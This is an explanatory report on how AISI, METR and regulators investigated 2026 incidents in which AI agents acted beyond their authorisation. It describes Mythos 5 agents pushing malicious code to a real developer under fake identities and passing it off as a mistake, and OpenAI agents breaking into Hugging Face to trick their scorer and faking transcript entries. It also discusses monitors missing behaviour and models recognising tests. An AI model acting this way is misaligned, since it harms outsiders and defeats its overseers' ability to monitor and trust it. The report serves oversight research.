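AISI confirmed an incident in its own tests that was similar to the developers' incidents, which neither institute confirmed from its own evidence. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents that AISI had given a hacking exercise started attacking real people on the internet. AISI published an account a week after it discovered the attacks, naming the models and their developers.

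### What the agents did

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models a total of 122 times, and each agent had to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
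|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing a single plan, so counting runs gives a better idea of how often things went wrong than counting actions.

That agent first tried permitted ways of solving the challenge, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When those failed, it concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked for a project it could tamper with. It chose one belonging to a real developer with no connection to the test. It got around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the developer to accept it.

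A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the code an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add it again. The developer never accepted the change. The episode lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

Anthropic later examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that agents in those runs published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts it had left behind and used them.

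AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought that several attempts had nearly succeeded and had failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI wrote in August that no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems. But XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic found Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight runs. Both accounts could be right if that computer was the agent's own machine inside the sandbox.

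### From the alert to the published report

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff got an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

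That was quick, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI's staff caught them through general security monitoring, because the evaluation had no real-time monitor of its own. If the agent hadn't used Tor, AISI might have learned of the attack from GitHub or the developer. XenoSpectrum also reports that the worst run ended when the agent reached its token limit, so the attack in that run may have ended before AISI shut everything down.

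AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its report on 4 August. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. GitHub has its own records, so its confirmation is evidence from outside AISI's control.

AISI promised three changes before it would resume its highest-risk cyber tests:

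- tighter limits on internet access
- monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test
- a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route

By 1 October, AISI had made the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing. It had used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra in September, which avoided the danger. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

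### What AISI's investigation found

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack.

Their method used compaction. When a transcript gets too long for a model to handle, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from that. The AISI team summarized the transcript from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer and the internet were real. In some trials they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet's responses. In others they asked it directly about the developer and the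 limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the team let it continue the task, it carried on the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. After the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. So the mistake about personas can't fully explain the attacks.

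Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the developer was simulated were also poor. When asked whether the developer was real, it cited the project's CLAUDE.md file in 90% of its answers. Programmers use such files to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so a real developer could easily have one. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that would let it finish its task.

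To see whether the incident was a fluke, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
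| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Some of these figures may not show how the models would behave under other conditions. GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fake in 89% of its runs, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room before the test ended, and might have attacked more often in a longer one. GPT-5.5's zero isn't very reassuring, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. An easier target might have changed the result.

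Even with complete logs, AISI could establish what the model did but not why. The evidence about motives relies heavily on the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, which may not reflect what drove them. The team suspects that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching convenient conclusions, but it didn't have the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

### Anthropic's analysis and the dispute over newer models

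On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In October, it counted nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That count fits AISI's totals, but Anthropic was analysing records of AISI's own test, so it is a second reading of the same evidence rather than an independent source.

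Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as one of its own, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic thought the agent in the AISI case strayed slightly less from its task, because it had tried permitted methods first.

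Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, XenoSpectrum reports. AISI would not credit the training, because the newer models were also much better at recognising alignment tests and may have behaved well for that reason. The possibility of being tested came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs.

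These positions are compatible, since training could have helped even if some of the improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested. But Anthropic has an interest in the more flattering explanation, and AISI's evidence gives a good reason to doubt it. Settling the question would probably take tests that the models can't recognise, and training details that Anthropic has and AISI lacks.

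### Whether the developers saw the text first

It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic or OpenAI saw AISI's August report before publication, or whether either could have changed it. AISI wrote that it had notified GitHub in advance and contacted other affected parties. It also wrote that it would "continue to work closely" with both developers on the investigation, so they probably knew about the incident by then, but this doesn't show that they approved the text.

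Anthropic was much more involved in October. The two teams shared and discussed their findings and published on the same day. They also agreed that a few researchers on each side could study the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted versions. AISI's investigation quotes Mythos 5's raw reasoning, which developers usually keep private, so Anthropic probably agreed to at least that disclosure. Both organisations still describe their analyses as independent.

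Other evaluators have been more explicit about a developer's rights over their work. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments that month and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). AISI did not say in its August post or the main text of its October investigation whether a developer had such a right. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

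### Why AISI could speak

AISI's own security staff discovered the problem and the logs were on AISI's systems, so it didn't need a developer to report anything or hand over records. Because the incident happened in its own test, AISI could also describe it without revealing much about a company's internal workings.

The incident would have been hard to keep quiet anyway. The malicious code was on a public website, where a member of the public had already challenged it. AISI also had to warn the people its test had affected, and any of them could have talked to a reporter.

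AISI probably had less to lose by naming the developers than it would have had a month earlier, because OpenAI had already disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic had reported incidents of its own on 30 July. AISI also accepted some of the blame, writing that its "evaluation design choices" had partly enabled the behaviour. A developer would find that easier to accept than a report in which only its model was blamed.

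AISI still chose to name two developers whose cooperation it needed, although it had hidden the models' names in its first published results. There is no sign that either developer punished it. Anthropic worked with AISI on the follow-up, and the interruption to AISI's testing in September came from the White House.

### Whether this was really a loss of control

A sceptic could say that AISI set the agents up to misbehave. It gave them internet access and turned off the filters, and it didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone. Some of the instructions also wrongly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. As CyberScoop noted, AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, unlike in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

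AISI accepted much of this. It warned that it had seen few events, under very specific conditions, and couldn't tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. But it pointed out that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened. It had also thought that models with alignment training didn't need to be told not to deceive strangers.

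The October results strengthen AISI's answer. In the simulated challenges, the instructions specified which target was in scope, and Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of its runs. AISI still treats the incident as evidence about AI systems in general. On 2 December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cited the incident as one of several cases in which agents hadn't behaved as intended.

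One of the test conditions was also less unusual than AISI's description suggests. AISI wrote that the models weren't commercially available in the configurations it tested. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its generally available sibling, Fable 5.

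AISI's August post called the behaviour "unsanctioned" and didn't use the phrase "loss of control". The phrase still fits, because nobody had authorised an attack on a real developer and the agent pursued one for more than a day before AISI noticed. The permissive setup doesn't change that, but it does make the incident a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### How far the case carries over to a developer's premises

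The incident shows that AISI can publish an embarrassing finding about named developers within a week when it has the evidence. It might not be able to do the same for an escape inside Anthropic or OpenAI, because the company would hold the logs and AISI would have to expose another organization's failure rather than admit its own.

Access to a developer's logs might not be enough for AISI to detect an escape. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. An AISI analyst who relied on a similar monitor to search the logs could miss an escape for the same reason.

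A denial would be harder still. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed, iTnews reported. Those were AISI's own records of tests it had designed. When Anthropic searched its records for incidents like its own, the first pass alone flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. To say that nothing similar had happened at a developer, AISI would need access to records on that scale and a reliable way to search them.

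## What invited outside investigators could establish

There is no public sign that AISI or CAISI has read a developer's records of a loss-of-control event. A few private researchers have, at developers' invitation. Most are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The researchers' work shows how much access it takes to verify an incident.

### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

In late July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and that, ideally, independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. On 29 July, METR agreed to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had admitted to eight days earlier.

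Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them:

- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' raw reasoning
- more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board
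- conversations with nine of its researchers
- free use of its models to analyse the data, worth roughly $400,000

The outside investigators took no payment. They couldn't run the internal-only model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for any data they wanted.

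The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good OpenAI's own investigation was and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but the investigators could describe the terms and say whether important information was missing. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal-only model, and let the investigators quote only thirty snippets of the agents' raw reasoning.

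OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and 13 July because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Those limits were reasonable for studying the attack, but they left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

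### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI said in July that its models were looking for the answers to their hacking test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to do something else.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag" as proof that it had broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and thought the automated scorer would also check how they had got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have switched that check on, and the agents could probably have just submitted the flags.

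Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others.

Hugging Face's logs could show which files the agents took, but finding out why required reading the agents' reasoning. An institute wouldn't need to know the motive to confirm that the attack had happened, only to judge whether something similar might happen again. If it had relied on OpenAI's July statement, it would have repeated the wrong explanation.

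### How far the investigators could trust the records

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board during the incident. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and they revised their report substantially as a result. If they had stopped after the first visit, their account of the incident would have been much poorer, even though they had real logs.

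They tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the set for the agents that wrote them. They estimated from this that they had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. An institute could use the same method to check whether a developer had held back transcripts, if it had a second set of records to compare them with.

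The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but couldn't rule it out.

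The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One copy missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

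### The objections from Congress

On 10 August, before the inquiry was published, Casar (2026) and 28 other members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked it to release the logs publicly. In one question, they asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public.

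OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring the members to its conference talk and blog post, the METR and Redwood inquiry, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software maker JFrog. Casar (2026) wrote back two days later that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He objected to the limited dates and said OpenAI still hadn't answered the question about internal events. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but didn't say how many times models had got onto the internet without permission.

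Casar had also asked whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency, and he noted that OpenAI named none in its reply. This is weak evidence that OpenAI hadn't told CAISI, because it could easily have said so in the reply if it had.

Senator Richard Blumenthal raised similar objections on 9 September. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the inquiry and limited its data to one week. He asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests. He also cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal wanted answers by 24 September, but no public reply seems to have appeared.

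He also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is right, the inquiry examined only one of several incidents, and its terms prevented the investigators from looking into the others.

In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data, and they called it "very forthcoming". It also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But OpenAI let these outsiders read only some of the logs. Publishing the raw logs could have given attackers working techniques and revealed private data from Hugging Face. Those risks are reasons to have a trusted outsider read all the logs in private instead.

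Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. An institute that depends on voluntary access would face the same pressure.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that claim for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

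METR's reviewers had read a fuller, internal version of the report. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view. But even the reviewers saw only what Anthropic had written about its models, not the underlying logs, so they could judge its argument but not check most of its facts.

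Anthropic has since offered METR much more. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff now work at the company, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can still make them remove some sensitive material, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

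The first results, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So they could publish a disagreement, but not most of the reasons for their views. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review, for which METR saw much less.

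Giving outsiders records can also help a developer find incidents it has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff collecting transcripts to give METR noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case, from January. Until then Anthropic, like OpenAI in mid-July, could have told an institute in good faith that it knew of no other incidents.

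Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority that Anthropic gives it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can withdraw its evaluators' access whenever it likes.

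### What verification requires

These cases suggest that an investigator needs five things to verify an incident independently. The table compares what the OpenAI inquiry had with what the institutes are known to have.

| Requirement | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Yes, though OpenAI supplied them | AISI has records of its own tests; neither is known to have a developer's incident logs |
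| Staff interviews | Nine researchers | Technical discussions about tests; no known right to ask about incidents |
| A complete time window | No, mostly one week | No known agreement covers this |
| Freedom to publish | Partial, since OpenAI could redact | Subject to confidentiality law and political approval |
| Independent choice of investigators | No, OpenAI invited them | Yes, but the developer can refuse to cooperate |

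An investigator can confirm an event without meeting all five conditions. A few authentic transcripts and matching logs from a victim could be enough, even if the developer chose the dates. For a denial, having records from the whole period in question matters most. Wijk and colleagues could have read every transcript from 7 to 13 July without error and still have known almost nothing about what happened in May.

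Both inquiries also began with something the company had already made public. OpenAI brought in investigators after it had admitted its part in the attack, and Anthropic asked METR to review a published risk report. In both cases, the outsiders weren't checking a rumour that the company hadn't acknowledged.

METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to confirm that the company had lost control of a model. Amodei's proposal, which Gyges quotes, gives embedded evaluators the job of reporting incidents, and people who work in the building every day have a fair chance of hearing about one. But the terms of METR's November reports let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which on a plain reading would include an undisclosed escape. Anthropic may never use the power that way. If it did, METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted something important, but not what it was.

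### Whether an institute could do the work better

AISI has enough qualified staff to carry out such an inquiry. Only three researchers carried out the OpenAI inquiry, and some of AISI's much larger technical staff have already done similar work on Mythos 5. CAISI would find it harder. A team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, would take up about a fifth of its staff, and the computing for an inquiry like the one at OpenAI would cost close to 3% of its annual budget if CAISI had to pay for it.

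Paying would, however, let an institute use another company's model to analyse the transcripts, instead of one that took part in the incident. The developer might well refuse to let a competitor's model read its data, so the institute might need to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

Security clearances would help if an incident involved classified work or if an intelligence agency held part of the evidence. They wouldn't have solved the main problem in these cases, which was that OpenAI and Anthropic redacted material to protect commercial secrets. Developers might still trust government officials with more of those secrets than they would trust a nonprofit with, since an American official who leaks them can go to prison. The threat of prison would also make it riskier for officials to tell the public what they learned.

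An institute's staff also don't depend on the developer for their jobs, and the developer can't choose which of them investigate. But ministers and the White House can stop the institutes from publishing. METR didn't need a politician's approval to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. AISI and CAISI could ask developers for the right to make similar disclosures, but they would also need their governments' permission to make them.

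## Incident-reporting laws and whether they would inform the institutes

The researchers who examined OpenAI's records needed an invitation from the company, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers to report incidents. None of these laws directs the reports to AISI or CAISI. An institute would learn of an internal event through them only if the law covered the event, the developer noticed it and complied, and the office that received the report passed it on.

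| Law | Who receives reports | Deadline | Can the public request a report? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | No | No, mostly starts 1 January 2027 |
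| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | Confidentiality rules apply | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 |

### What the American states count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes developers report "critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
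- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

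Losing control of a model is therefore not reportable in itself. If an agent spent a weekend on machines nobody had assigned to it, the company would not have to report it unless the agent hurt someone or deceived the company in a very alarming way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies this definition, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (RAISE Act) uses the same four categories.

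The three laws clearly cover models that developers use only internally. They apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not it has been released, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But developers often don't publish how much computing they used to train a model, so an outsider may not know whether the laws cover the model involved in a rumoured incident.

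California and Illinois require an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. New York's rules are much the same, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each will publish a yearly summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If California received one report in a year, its summary might reveal that some developer had an incident, but not which one.

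California also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. An honest assessment might well mention an escape, but these summaries are also confidential.

California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A lie about an escaped model might break this rule, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. In mid-July, OpenAI could have denied involvement in the Hugging Face attack without breaking the rule.

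### The OpenAI incident under the state laws

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an August 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien judged that the incident probably fell below the reporting threshold in all three states.

The first three categories clearly don't fit, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and some faked entries in their transcripts. OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of its own staff, so the exception for tests might not apply. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer. A regulator would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of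 catastrophe, which OpenAI's lawyers would surely dispute.

Even if the incident was reportable, California's deadline wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after it told the public.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. These fines are small for the developers they apply to, which all have annual revenue above $500 million, though a company may worry more about the publicity.

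### The EU's rules and the dispute over unreleased models

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

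Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the incident's severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Updates are due every four weeks after that, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, which is far more than the American states require.

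OpenAI has signed the code. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a breach, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer never put on the market.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident-reporting duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act probably applies only to models already on the market. The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (Article 2(8)). He calls this gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

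*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out a case for wider coverage. The Act applies to developers that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". That definition could cover a company that gives its European staff an unreleased model. Pistillo would exempt a model or system only if its developer built and used it solely for scientific research and development.

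That reading might still not catch OpenAI's prototype, which a few staff used for research. It also rests largely on provisions about AI systems, while the reporting duty concerns models. Recital 97, which guides how courts read the Act, says that the duties on models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. Breaking into another company's servers would be hard to describe as purely internal, though a weekend escape that never left the developer's own machines would fit that description much better.

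The duty might apply however the dispute is resolved, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part in the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

OpenAI filed a report about its agents' use of an abandoned German wiki as a message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received it but wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web. In September, a spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about another incident, involving the software library service RubyGems, but that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

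These answers are more direct than anything the institutes have said about a developer's incident, but they only cover the reporting of incidents. The first confirms that OpenAI reported something, on OpenAI's authority, and the second shows that a missing report doesn't mean there was no incident.

The AI Office can also demand evidence, which neither institute can do. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that supplies incomplete information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

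By mid-October, the AI Office had used these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's incidents to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. If the companies answer in full, the office may know more about those incidents than AISI or CAISI does. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) found that the office publishes nothing about its use of such powers, so its answers to the public may stay brief.

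### Whether reports would reach AISI or CAISI

California and Illinois allow officials to send incident reports to the federal government, and New York lets its office send them to other government bodies. None of the three states requires this, and officials may withhold a report to protect trade secrets or security. Officials at a state emergency office would probably think of the Department of Homeland Security before CAISI. No public record shows that CAISI has received a report this way.

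If CAISI did receive an incident report, it would have the developer's short description of the event but no logs, so it would know about the incident but could not independently confirm it.

An employee might be a better source. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain concerns to "a federal authority", which on a natural reading includes CAISI. The employee must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A safety engineer who saw an agent escape without hurting anyone might not be sure they met that test. The protection doesn't mention foreign governments, so an engineer who contacted AISI couldn't rely on it.

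AISI is also badly placed to receive the EU's reports. Article 78 of the AI Act binds the Commission to confidentiality and lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but AISI isn't a regulator. The Commission could presumably tell AISI something in general terms, but nothing in the Act requires it to.

Britain has no equivalent law. The closest duty is in data protection law, which gives companies 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office about certain breaches of personal data. An escaped agent that touched only code and model weights wouldn't trigger this duty.

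In his answer to the March 2026 parliamentary question about incidents in critical national infrastructure, published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan described no other procedure for reporting them. He said that AISI's collaboration with developers "enables information-sharing", but most of what he listed was information AISI produces itself, such as the vulnerabilities its tests had found and the insights it passes to other departments.

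### Proposals that would change this

Several proposals would give the American or British government more power over developers. None appears to have become law by early December 2026. Based on published descriptions, the table shows whether each would help an institute confirm an internal event.

| Proposal | Last known status | Records access? | Duty to notify? | Right to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
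| Compulsory testing in the UK | Ministers hadn't ruled it out; no known bill | No | No | Not specified |
| Apply Executive Order 14409 to internal models | Think-tank proposal; no sign of adoption | Perhaps some | No | No |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | In a House committee in June | No | No | No |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, not introduced by mid-2026 | For auditors | None described | None described |
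| House bill on security audits | Proposed in July | For auditors | None described | None described |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee in September | None described | None described | None described |

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Compulsory testing has attracted the most attention in Britain. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He also said that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A law would make that access more secure and could extend it to other developers, but it would not give AISI a developer's records.

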